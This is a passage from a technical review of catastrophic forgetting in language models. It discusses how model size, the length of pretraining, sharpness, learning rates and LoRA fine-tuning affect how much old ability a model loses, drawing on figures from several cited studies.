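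In the formula, replaying pretraining text has the same effect as enlarging the model. If pretraining text makes up 1% of the mixture, 1 + B·p is 6.44, which is equivalent to having about 6.4 times as many parameters. The smallest model's middle term then falls to 0.16 nats. In one run with this mixture, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text by the turning point.

The exponents also show how model size trades off against data. On arXiv papers, ten times as many parameters cut the middle term by a factor of 5.5, and ten times as much new text doubles it. A model therefore needs about 2.5 times as many parameters to offset ten times as much new text.

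The results vary a lot with the kind of text. These are the middle terms, in nats, that the fitted constants give for 30 million new tokens:

| New text | 41M parameters | 1.27B parameters | 41M parameters, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 1.76 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| arXiv papers | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Wikipedia | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Web pages (OpenWebText2) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

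The largest model forgets slightly more when learning mathematics exercises than the smallest does when learning Wikipedia. From the smallest model to the largest, the forgetting term falls by a factor of 13 for exercises and papers but only by a factor of 3 for web pages, which resemble the pretraining text. On mathematics, 1% replay reduces the smallest model's forgetting more than a 31-fold increase in size would.

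### How far to trust the formula

The constant E is 0.05 or 0.06 for every kind of text and depends little on what the model learns. Pretraining ended with a very low learning rate, and fine-tuning raised it again, which undid some of the benefit of the low rate. The researchers expect the same effect even if a model continues training on its pretraining text. For the largest model on arXiv papers, E accounts for more than half of the total rise.

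The formula fits well, with an average error of about 0.5%. When fitted only to the three smaller models and to datasets of up to 3 million tokens, it predicted the results for the two larger models on larger datasets with an average error of 0.83%. Both errors are percentages of the whole pretraining loss. If that loss is 3 nats, 0.83% is 0.025 nats, about half of the largest model's middle term on arXiv papers. The small percentages therefore make the formula look more informative about how much large models forget than it is.

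The learning rates may also have favoured the larger models. The researchers fine-tuned each model at one thirtieth of its peak pretraining rate, and that peak was 0.001 for the three smaller models but 0.0003 for the two larger ones. A lower rate usually reduces forgetting. The difference in rates probably doesn't explain the whole trend, since the three smaller models shared a rate and the formula fitted to them alone predicted the larger models' results fairly well.

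Larger models may also have reached the turning point sooner, which would have given them less time to forget. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, found that larger models need fewer passes over a dataset to memorize 90% of it. At least the larger Apple models didn't avoid forgetting by failing to learn, because they also reached a lower loss on the new text. (They probably started with a lower one too.)

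Even in these experiments, the Apple researchers found that forgetting wasted substantially more computing hours in larger models. Fine-tuning on arXiv papers erased up to 80% of the progress that the smaller models had made in pretraining. Larger models lost a smaller share, but the largest had taken about 610 times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Losing 1% of its pretraining would therefore waste over seven times as much computation as losing 80% of the smallest model's.

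### Text that a model sees once

Tirumala and colleagues had earlier studied a different kind of forgetting, the loss of memorized text, and found that larger models forget less. They interrupted training on Wikipedia articles, trained the model once on a set of articles it had not seen, and then resumed the original training. They measured memory of the inserted text by how often the model's most probable next token was correct. This share fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher value in larger models. In a model with 125 million parameters, that value was almost the same whether the text was inserted earlier or later in training.

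This is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because the later training used more of the same kind of text. The measure also counts every correct prediction, whether or not the model remembers the passage. Larger models are better at predicting even unfamiliar Wikipedia articles, so some of their advantage may not come from memory.

### Better models have more to lose

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. (Yun Luo is not the Luo who worked on the artificial grammar experiment.) They trained four versions of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, with 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters, on five writing tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining how sentences relate, and writing headlines.

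After fine-tuning on each task, Luo and colleagues tested the model on knowledge, reasoning and reading, and calculated the percentage drop from its original score. Averaged over the five tasks, the drop in knowledge grew with model size, from 9.5% for the smallest model to 10.7%, 14.6% and 18.4% for the larger ones. The drop in reasoning was 6.7% for the smallest model and 13.6% for the largest. They also tested two sizes of mT0, which has a different architecture, and the larger one again forgot more.

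They suggest that the larger models forgot more because they started with higher scores. All the models ended with similar scores. The knowledge test, MMLU, offers four answers to each question, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. The smallest BLOOMZ started at 27.2%, only about two points above chance, so its score had little room to fall. The largest model's score fell from 33.1% to 25.6%.

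The reading test, RACE, makes for a better comparison because even the smallest model began well above chance. It also has four answers per question. These are the scores before the first writing task and after the last, with the loss calculated in three ways:

| Parameters | Before | After | Points lost | Share of score lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 36.8% | 27.3% | 9.5 | 26% | 81% |
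| 1.7B | 42.7% | 30.1% | 12.6 | 29% | 71% |
| 3B | 48.3% | 31.4% | 16.9 | 35% | 73% |
| 7.1B | 48.8% | 33.1% | 15.7 | 32% | 66% |

The smallest model began 11.8 points above chance and lost 9.5 of them, or 81%. The largest began 23.8 points above chance and lost 15.7, or 66%. So the largest model forgot more in points and by the percentage drop that Luo and colleagues used, but less as a share of its above-chance score.

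The above-chance score better measures how well a model retains knowledge, because it corrects for lucky guesses. Someone choosing a model may care more about the final score, and the largest model did best on that too. The RACE result is therefore not evidence that larger models store knowledge less securely.

Subtracting 25 points also has a weakness, because it assumes that a model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer. The larger mT0 fell from 31.0% to 20.1% on MMLU. If it had only forgotten the answers, it should still have got about 25% of them right, so fine-tuning had probably changed how it chose among the options. Luo and colleagues also taught the writing tasks in only one order, and a different order might have changed the amount of forgetting.

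### Answers that change from right to wrong

Harmon and colleagues avoid part of this problem by following individual questions. They also estimate how many answers a model truly knew before the extra training, which sets an upper limit on how many it could forget. They applied this to nearly 30 combinations of models and further training. One set consisted of Qwen 2.5 models that the developers had trained further on computer code:

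| Parameters | Known before | Forgotten (points) | Share of known answers forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 50.9% | 6.8 | 13.4% |
| 7B | 60.4% | 7.6 | 12.6% |
| 14B | 71.8% | 8.0 | 11.1% |
| 32B | 74.6% | 6.4 | 8.6% |

As models grow from 3 to 14 billion parameters, the number of points forgotten rises while the share of known answers forgotten falls. The same pattern appeared on RACE, with a different family of models and a different kind of training.

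The advantage of larger models was clearer after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests. The share of known answers forgotten was 17% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 9% in the 32-billion-parameter version. After training on a small set of worked reasoning examples, the share was 12% at 7 billion parameters and 5% at 32 billion.

The category that Harmon and colleagues call knowledge was a substantial exception to this trend, though the average doesn't show it. In that category, instruction tuning made the four Qwen 2.5 models forget 14%, 26%, 30% and 22% of what they had known, from smallest to largest. The category mixes general facts with questions about short stories and an object-counting task, so these results don't show that larger models are worse at keeping facts.

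Harmon and colleagues tested models that other developers had trained, so they could not make sure that the learning rate and other settings were comparable across sizes. The coding models also seemed to forget much more when the prompt had no worked examples, because they often followed an answer with code or put the answer inside code. Larger models may appear to forget less in such tests partly because they are better at keeping to the expected format.

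### Size relative to the new data

Model size may matter mainly relative to how much new material the model has to learn. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) fine-tuned models to translate between English and a few other languages, then tested them on language pairs missing from the fine-tuning data, such as German to Czech after training on German–English and Czech–English.

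Fine-tuning on 117,000 pairs of sentences caused little forgetting in most of the models. Fine-tuning on 54 million pairs caused much more, and the smaller model in each family forgot more than the larger one. In M2M-124, a model built for translation, the version with 175 million parameters lost 7.5 points on COMET, a measure of translation quality, when translating between two languages that the fine-tuning data paired only with English. The version with 615 million parameters improved on the same kind of translation. Both versions did very badly when translating into a language missing from the fine-tuning data.

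The two datasets covered different languages and differed in quality, so Liu and Niehues also took samples of different sizes from the larger one. Forgetting was slight with 12,000 sentences per language pair, noticeable with 120,000, and severe with 1.2 million. They conclude that model size relative to the amount of new data is a major cause of forgetting.

This agrees with the direction of the Apple formula, though that formula doesn't depend on a simple ratio. On arXiv papers, for example, doubling both the model and the dataset would cut the formula's middle term by about a quarter. The formula's constants also may not apply here, because 54 million sentence pairs are far more text than the Apple researchers used.

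Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, was the largest model in the study, yet it forgot a lot even with the small dataset. Before fine-tuning, 85% of its translations between two languages other than English were in the right language, and afterwards only 22% were. Every example in the new data had English on one side, and Liu and Niehues think the model learned this pattern. When they wrote the instructions in the target language, 82% of the translations were in the right language, and their quality was higher than before fine-tuning. Llama 3 was therefore large enough to learn the new data without this loss, but its size did not prevent the loss under the original instructions.

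### No consistent trend up to 80 billion parameters

*CapTrack* covers a wider range of sizes, with seven instruction-tuned models of 4 to 80 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The researchers fine-tuned them on legal and medical data and tested them on 28 benchmarks. They found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting. The clearest exception was citing sources, where smaller models lost more. They also report that losses in mathematics, keeping to a required format and covering the main points of an answer occurred mostly in small and medium-sized models.

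The lack of a general trend matters because these models are closer to the ones people use, but the study doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of size. Its group of large models contains one Llama and one Qwen, but no Gemma. The Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its total of 80 billion isn't directly comparable with the others. Results also differed greatly between families. Instruction fine-tuning on legal data lowered knowledge and skills scores by 11.3% in Gemma and 4.3% in Llama, but Qwen's stayed stable. The average for each size therefore depends heavily on which families it includes.

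The models also learned different amounts. After the same kind of legal training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama improved by 9.6% on a benchmark of legal tasks, the 70-billion-parameter Llama did not improve, and the largest Qwen got slightly worse. Comparing only how much they forgot therefore doesn't measure the trade-off between learning and forgetting.

CapTrack also defines forgetting more broadly than most studies, counting changes in answer length and in the use of bullet points and emojis. More spare capacity or better-separated knowledge would not obviously make a model keep using emojis, so the lack of a size trend in these habits is weak evidence about how models store knowledge.

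### Differences in training

The choice of learning rate may have biased the results of the Apple study and Luo and colleagues' study in opposite directions. Luo and colleagues used a rate of 0.00002 for every size of BLOOMZ, while the Apple researchers used a lower rate for their larger models. Larger models often need lower rates, so the same rate may be low for a small model but too high for a large one. Cho and colleagues' tests on Qwen3 showed that the learning rate alone can make a large difference.

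The amount of pretraining is another difference. The Apple researchers aimed for 100 tokens per parameter at every size, but the actual figure ranged from about 124 for the smallest model to 79 for the largest. In many public model families, such as Qwen3, all sizes train on roughly the same text, so the smaller models see far more tokens per parameter. A small model from such a family is also closer to saturation, so if it forgets more, its size may not be the only reason.

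Earlier instruction tuning also matters. The 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, began with a much better reading score than BLOOM (48.8% against 38.3%), but by Luo and colleagues' measure it then lost 27% of its score, while BLOOM lost 12%. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, began slightly ahead of LLaMA (44.5% against 41.4%) and lost 10% of its score, while LLaMA lost 32%.

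Instruction tuning can therefore add habits that later training may erase, or make a model more robust to later training. The Apple researchers started from models without instruction tuning, while CapTrack used only models with it. Some of the forgetting CapTrack measured may be the loss of habits added by instruction tuning, and this loss might not depend on model size in the same way as the loss of knowledge from pretraining.

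Loss and accuracy may also respond differently to size. A large model could develop a bad habit when answering multiple-choice questions while its predictions of ordinary text hardly change. Forgetting can even appear to have stopped by one measure but not the other. In many of Tirumala and colleagues' experiments, the share of correct predictions had levelled off while the loss on the inserted text was still rising.

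The evidence that larger models don't forget less is weaker than it first looks, because Luo and colleagues' result on reading reverses when the measure accounts for guessing, and CapTrack confounds size with model family. The evidence that they do forget less comes from several kinds of models, but in most of it the larger models also had another advantage, such as a lower learning rate or fewer tokens per parameter. Larger models probably do lose a smaller share of their old abilities, but how much smaller depends heavily on the new data and the training settings.

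### What a size effect would show

Separable storage and spare capacity both predict that larger models forget less, so even a perfectly controlled experiment showing this effect would not distinguish between them. A larger model can store more bits, so the same amount of new text takes up a smaller share of its capacity. Its layers are also usually wider, so old and new material can overlap less.

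A rough calculation shows how hard it is to separate the two. The smallest Apple model represents each token with 512 numbers and the largest with 2,048. In the linear memory described earlier, if inputs point in random directions, the average damage from new items is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. It would therefore fall by a factor of 4, whereas the formula for arXiv papers gives a factor of 13. The remaining factor of about 3 could come from a better arrangement of what the model stores, but it could equally come from unused parameters, smaller corrections or the lower learning rate. (The largest model also has three times as many layers, which the linear memory ignores.)

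The exponents don't show which explanation is right either. In the simplest version of the capacity view, new text takes up a share of the model proportional to D/N, and forgetting grows in proportion to that share, so both exponents would be 1. The fitted values range from 0.32 to 0.81 for model size and from 0.10 to 0.48 for the amount of new text. A more complicated capacity account could explain these values, but so could an account based on separation. The Apple researchers attribute their results to capacity, but they didn't measure how full their models were or how much old and new representations overlapped.

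A third possible explanation is that larger models have better access to hidden knowledge. Marek and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss, which removes the larger model's initial advantage but does not rule out any of the three explanations.

Larger models might forget less because they have more spare room or because they can store things in more separate directions. Comparing models of different sizes can't distinguish these explanations, since adding parameters increases both the room and the number of directions. In Ramasesh and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, larger ResNets forgot clearly less only when they had been pretrained, which suggests varying the amount of pretraining while holding size fixed. Longer pretraining should reduce forgetting if it mainly separates what the model stores, and increase forgetting if it mainly uses up the remaining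 room.

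## How the amount of pretraining changes forgetting

For a fixed model size, the separation view predicts that longer pretraining reduces forgetting, while the spare-capacity view predicts that it increases forgetting. Both could be right at different stages, with more pretraining reducing forgetting at first and increasing it once the model runs short of spare capacity. If so, this shift should come later in larger models.

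Most of the evidence comes from networks with no pretraining and from language models with far more pretraining than is usual for their size.

### Networks without pretraining

Training networks from scratch separates the effect of size from that of pretraining. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022) trained small image networks on several tasks in turn and varied their width, the number of units in each layer. In one experiment, the networks learned to read handwritten digits in five tasks, with the images rotated a further 22.5 degrees each time. On average, accuracy on a task fell 36.9 points from its peak in networks of width 32 and 26.7 points in networks of width 2,048. In the other experiment, convolutional networks learned 20 tasks of five categories each. Making the layers eight times as wide reduced the average drop in accuracy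 from 37.3 to 29.4 points. The wider networks also learned the new tasks slightly better, so learning less doesn't explain why they forgot less.

Adding layers did not help, which is awkward for a simple capacity account. These three convolutional networks have similar numbers of parameters:

| Layers | Parameters | Accuracy after learning all tasks together | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
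| 10 (widest) | 3.72M | 84.8% | 29.4 |
| 16 | 3.24M | 85.1% | 37.0 |
| 28 (narrowest) | 3.58M | 84.7% | 36.2 |

All three networks had enough capacity for the 20 tasks, since they did equally well when they learned them together. When they learned the tasks in sequence, the wide, shallow network forgot least. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that in wider networks the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular and the weights changed less relative to their size. Width therefore separates tasks to some extent even without pretraining, much as extra dimensions did in the linear memory.

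Goldfarb and Hand (2022), in *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*, proved a version of this for linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Their second task keeps the answers of the first but rotates the inputs at random. With n examples per task and p parameters, the error on the first task very probably rises by no more than

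66 √(n/p)

times the error of a model that always predicts zero, plus a term that is small unless the inputs are very noisy. Learning n new examples changes the weights in only n directions. If p is much larger than n, those directions barely overlap with the ones the first task depends on. The constant is very loose, though. The bound says nothing useful until there are about 4,400 parameters per example, while in their simulations forgetting already shrank with 20 or fewer.

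A random rotation of everything is also an unusually kind test, because it makes the two tasks almost unrelated. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, rotated only a share α of the dimensions. With an unlimited number of parameters, the worst-case forgetting comes to

α²(1 − α)²,

on a scale where the old answers have a squared size of 1. The linear memory gives the same formula. Rotating a share α of the dimensions leaves an overlap of 1 − α between an old input and its new version. The model therefore already produces a share 1 − α of the right answer for the new version, and needs a correction of α. Multiplying the two and squaring the result gives the formula.

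Forgetting is again worst at intermediate values of α. At α = 0.5 it is 0.0625, compared with 1 in a model with no spare directions. Extra parameters therefore reduce forgetting by a factor of 16, but the rest remains however many are added.

### Lazy training and feature learning

Unlike these linear models, a real network can change its input directions as it learns. Whether width reduces forgetting depends on how much those directions change.

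A very wide network can learn a task by changing each weight only a little, because so many weights contribute to each answer. Its activations for a given input stay almost the same during training, and the network behaves much like a linear model with fixed features. Researchers call this lazy training. In the feature-learning regime, the activations change substantially as the network learns to encode patterns that suit the task. Which regime a network is in depends partly on how the designer scales its output and learning rate as the layers get wider.

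Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, trained ResNets on a sequence of CIFAR-10 tasks under both kinds of scaling. Forgetting fell with width under the lazy scaling but not under the scaling that preserves feature learning. They also varied the strength of feature learning continuously between 0 (lazy) and 1. Forgetting stayed low up to a certain strength and rose sharply beyond it, and greater width reduced it only below that point. Average accuracy was highest at a strength of about 0.1, because the laziest networks forgot little but learned the new tasks less well.

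This helps settle a dispute about width. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, found that wider convolutional networks did not forget less if they trained to convergence on every task. Mirzadeh and colleagues had made only five passes through each task's data. Graldi and colleagues repeated the comparison and found that longer training takes a network further out of the lazy regime. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) also reports a benefit from width in the lazy regime when training stops early. (Wenger and colleagues attribute the benefit in briefly trained networks mainly to poorer learning of each task, which doesn't fit the earlier results, where the wider networks learned better.)

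In another experiment directly relevant to pretraining, Graldi and colleagues divided a larger set of photographs into tasks with either a few categories or many. After a first task with many categories, networks with strong feature learning hardly changed their activations during later tasks, much like lazy networks. Increasing feature learning beyond a certain strength now reduced forgetting, and greater width helped again. With only two categories per task, the activations kept changing.

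Their explanation is that a broad first task supplies features that later tasks can reuse. This would account for Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that larger size clearly reduced forgetting in ResNets only after pretraining. But this protection differs from the kind the separation view describes. Old and new tasks may share most of their features, and the old features survive because learning the new task requires little change to them.

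### More pretraining, worse fine-tuned models

More pretraining can instead make language models harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. They trained each copy to follow instructions, using the learning rate that worked best for that copy.

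Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining were always better. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and about 2% on science questions. It performed roughly as well as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues use the term catastrophic overtraining for cases where pretraining a model beyond some point makes it worse after fine-tuning or other modification. When they instead fine-tuned the copies to answer questions about images, performance on images kept improving with more pretraining, but the losses on text benchmarks grew. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, those losses were larger than the gains from the extra pretraining.

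They saw no such decline in a model with 7 billion parameters, also pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may still decline with more pretraining, since 3 trillion tokens is about 3,000 per parameter for the smaller model but only 430 for the larger one. The smaller model's decline began at around 2.5 trillion tokens, and the larger one would need about 17.5 trillion to reach the same number of tokens per parameter.

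A model can forget more during fine-tuning and still end up better. Suppose extra pretraining lowers the pretraining loss from 3.0 to 2.9 but increases the damage from the same fine-tuning from 0.1 to 0.15. The fine-tuned model then ends at 3.05 instead of 3.1. If the damage had increased to 0.3, the model would have ended at 3.2, worse than without the extra pretraining. Springer and colleagues call the growth in damage progressive sensitivity. Overtraining begins when the damage grows faster than the pretrained model improves.

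The OLMo checkpoints all came from one training run in which the learning rate fell over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. For the 30-million-parameter model, this range is about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter.

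They then fine-tuned these models on mathematics, code, question answering and text classification. At a given fine-tuning learning rate, the more pretraining a model had, the more fine-tuning worsened its predictions of pretraining text. They measured this in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which if anything understates the trend, because the same rise in loss adds less perplexity to a model that starts with lower perplexity.

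Choosing the learning rate separately for each model helped in some cases, because a more heavily pretrained model sometimes needed only a low learning rate. But on four of the six datasets, the fine-tuned models' predictions of pretraining text still got worse beyond some amount of pretraining. Lower learning rates would have delayed this, but the models would have learned less of the new task.

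### Damage from random noise

Springer and colleagues also added random noise to their models' weights, and the same amount of noise did more harm the longer a model had pretrained. Random noise contains nothing for a model to store, so this harm can't come from new material displacing old in a full store, though the earlier results fit that explanation.

The result doesn't clear the full store altogether, because a fuller store might also be easier to damage. The local formula from earlier shows why. If the noise has the same variance s² in every weight, the expected rise in loss is about

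½ s² (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …),

where the h's are the curvatures of the pretraining loss along the separate directions in which the weights can move. This sum can grow because more directions have come to matter, as they would in a store that is filling up. It can also grow because the same directions have become steeper, which would make the model more fragile without making it any fuller. The noise test can't tell these apart.

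### Why learning more can make a network more fragile

Springer and colleagues explain the growing sensitivity using a simple network of two matrices multiplied together, with no nonlinear function between them. It is pretrained to reproduce a third matrix made up of d independent patterns with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > σ₃ and so on. Earlier work had shown that such a network learns the patterns one at a time, strongest first.

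Until the network learns a pattern, both of its matrices are close to zero along it. Noise in one matrix then does little harm there, because the other matrix multiplies it by almost nothing. Once the network has learned the pattern, the noise gets through. Learning pattern n therefore lowers the ordinary loss by σₙ² but adds 2dγ²σₙ to the damage from noise, where γ is the noise's standard deviation. In the ideal case, the loss after noise changes by

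(2dγ² − σₙ) σₙ.

With 100 patterns and γ = 0.1, the first term in the bracket is 2. Learning a pattern of strength 5 lowers the loss after noise by 15, while learning one of strength 1 raises it by 1. As pretraining continues, the network learns weaker and weaker patterns, and eventually the added sensitivity to noise from each new pattern raises the loss more than learning the pattern lowers it.

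Fine-tuning works similarly in this network. The new task has the same patterns at different strengths. Suppose a pattern has strength 1 in pretraining and 3 in the new task. If the network never learned the pattern, its strength in the network stays at zero during fine-tuning, and it contributes 1² = 1 to the pretraining loss. If the network did learn it, fine-tuning moves its strength to 3, and it contributes (3 − 1)² = 4, so the better-trained network ends up worse at its original task. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained network delays this, but the network then learns the new task less well.

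The theory undermines the pair of predictions at the start of this section. The network has room for all d patterns and keeps them as separate as possible by storing them at right angles to each other. It still forgets more after longer pretraining, because it has learned more that fine-tuning can disturb. So an increase in forgetting isn't enough to show that a model is full or that it has begun to store patterns less separately.

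But the fine-tuning half of the theory assumes that the two tasks require different outputs for the same inputs, so no network could satisfy both, however large. Teaching a model law or Python rarely conflicts so directly with what it learned before, and Marek and colleagues' replay experiments showed that real models can often keep both the old and the new knowledge.

### Full or fragile?

Watts and colleagues compared models of the same size and pretraining loss and found that they forgot different amounts. If fullness were the main cause, the models should have forgotten about equally. The researchers used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to train their flatter models. At each step, SAM first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training away from places where a small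 change to the weights raises the loss a lot.

With ordinary pretraining, once the loss of the 60-million-parameter models had fallen to around 3.43, further pretraining made them worse at predicting the pretraining text after they were fine-tuned on code, music or mathematics. Models pretrained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) kept getting better at this throughout the range that Watts and colleagues tested, and they forgot less than ordinary models with the same starting loss. SAM also reduced the damage from random noise. In the most heavily pretrained models, rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the loss by only a third to a half as much with SAM as with ordinary pretraining.

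Simpler changes to pretraining also reduced later forgetting. A higher peak learning rate helped, even when it made the pretrained model slightly worse. Shortening the final stage, in which the learning rate falls, helped too. A final stage lasting 20% of training produced the best model before fine-tuning, but 5%, the shortest length tested, gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting.

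The most telling case is OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. Watts and colleagues trained it on 50 billion more, once with the usual optimizer and once with SAM. The two versions scored almost the same on benchmarks, 43.2 and 42.9. After fine-tuning, the SAM version had forgotten 31% less on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on instruction following, though it had no advantage on music. The extra training was little more than 1% of the original amount, so it's unlikely to have freed much capacity if the model was already full.

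Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to the falling learning rate. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, a step along a direction of curvature h multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and lands further away than it began. A high learning rate therefore keeps the weights out of sharply curved regions, and lowering it lets them in. Cutting the rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit on curvature from 200 to 2,000. (Language models use more complicated optimizers, so the rule is only a rough guide for them.)

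Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness in checkpoints of several open models by measuring how much random noise changed their predictions. In two of them, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, which was most of the run, and rose steeply when the rate came down. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning and the change in activations jumped at the same point. If the model had become fragile simply because it was using up its capacity, the increase should have been gradual.

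The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues' small models seem to contradict it, because they all ended at a learning rate of zero and the heavily pretrained ones still forgot more. But those runs lowered the rate gradually over almost their whole length, so a model trained on 32 times as many tokens also trained on 32 times as many at low rates. The design controls for the final learning rate but not for how long the model spent near it. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' results on rounding suggest that this duration matters, since a tenfold increase in training made little difference to the damage after the final stage.

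Fragility probably explains most of what Springer and colleagues found, and developers can reduce it without enlarging the model or cutting its training data. Fullness still matters in extreme cases, such as Marek and colleagues' tiny model, which couldn't learn English and Spanish well even when trained on both together. The two may also be related, because weights in a sharply curved region have to be precise, and a model that depends on more precise weights is in a sense using more of its storage. But the experiments with SAM show that the amount of text a model has been trained on doesn't by itself determine how precise its weights must be.

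### Whether tokens per parameter reconciles the results

Ramasesh and colleagues found that longer pretraining reduced forgetting in image networks. Perhaps those networks were not trained long enough, for their size, to reach the range where more pretraining is harmful.

The two sets of results can be roughly compared because an image label and a token carry similar amounts of information. Picking one of 26,000 image categories takes at most about 15 bits, and so does picking one of 32,000 tokens. With 14 million images, the smallest of the three transformers was trained on about 2.5 different labelled images per parameter and the largest on 0.16. Repeated passes through the images added no new labels. Springer and colleagues' models were trained on more than 40 tokens per parameter, and some on thousands. The two ranges don't overlap, so pretraining could well make models less prone to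 forgetting at first and more prone to it later.

The studies also measured different kinds of forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues mainly measured how much performance on one fine-tuned task fell after fine-tuning on another, and longer pretraining makes both tasks easier. Springer and colleagues measured the loss of abilities learned in pretraining, and a model pretrained for longer has more of them to lose. This difference could produce opposite trends even at the same number of tokens per parameter.

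The ratio of pretraining tokens to parameters does not reliably predict forgetting by itself. SmolLM3 was trained on thousands of tokens per parameter before its learning rate fell, with no sign of rising sharpness. Watts and colleagues pretrained models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on about 800 tokens per parameter, and the choice of optimizer still strongly affected forgetting at every size.

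## Low-rank adaptation compared with full fine-tuning

Another way to test these explanations is to start from one pretrained model and restrict what fine-tuning can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most popular alternative to full fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, lets each weight matrix change in only a few directions. If old and new knowledge mostly use different directions, such a restricted change might leave the old knowledge intact. Models fine-tuned with LoRA do often forget less, but this is partly because they learn less, and depending on the learning rate, they can forget more than fully fine-tuned models.

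### How LoRA works

LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + (α/r) B A.

If W is an m × n matrix, B is m × r and A is r × n. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the update can act, and the constant α scales the update. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the model starts out unchanged.

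A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models with 7 billion parameters, has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the original count. At rank 256, the two together have 12.5% of the original count. Training so few numbers saves a lot of memory, which is the main reason people use LoRA.

At rank 16, A reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 into a change in the output. Any input at right angles to all 16 rows of A gives the same output as before, so the layer's behaviour can't change along 4,080 independent input directions. But the formula doesn't guarantee that old knowledge depends on those directions rather than the other 16.

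### Llama 2 on code and mathematics

Most later work starts from the comparison that Biderman, Portes and colleagues made in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. Some runs used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, and others made up to 16 passes through 73 to 103 million tokens of question-answer pairs. They first searched for the best learning rate for each method.

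"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" tested new learning with programming problems and school mathematics. It measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science, on which random guessing would score about 0.33.

| Training data | New task: full | New task: LoRA | Old tasks: full | Old tasks: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 0.263 | 0.224 | 0.545 | 0.617 |
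| Mathematical web pages | 0.293 | 0.203 | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| Programming questions | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.414 | 0.509 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.642 | 0.634 | 0.559 | 0.567 |

(The new-task scores are the best that each method reached, while the old-task scores come from long runs, so the two don't always describe the same model. The LoRA scores are for rank 256, except 0.509, which is for rank 64.)

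After training on 20 billion tokens of Python, the model fine-tuned with LoRA had kept more of its old abilities than the fully fine-tuned model but had learned less. Full fine-tuning reached about the same programming score as LoRA did after only 4 billion tokens. In mathematics, the two methods caused almost equal forgetting. The mathematical web pages caused the least forgetting of the four datasets, probably because they contain a lot of ordinary English, which would work as a mild form of replay.

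It is more useful to compare models that have learned equally well. For Python code, full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA at any programming score both methods reached. For programming questions, LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. But for mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting, and for mathematical web pages it reached much higher scores than LoRA without forgetting more. Biderman and colleagues say these mixed results make it hard to conclude that the two methods offer fundamentally different trade-offs.

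"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" also measures the rank of the weight changes that full fine-tuning makes. The rank here is the number of directions needed to account for 90% of the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights. After only 250 million tokens of code, it was already 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA ranks, and it rose with further training.

This could explain why LoRA learned less code, but it doesn't show that the task requires a high rank. Adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar pattern. Abro and Tahir's repair also discarded the weaker parts of the change from full fine-tuning, with little loss of performance on the new tasks. Much of the high rank may therefore be noise from training, which can harm the model without helping it learn.

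### Rank, training time and forgetting

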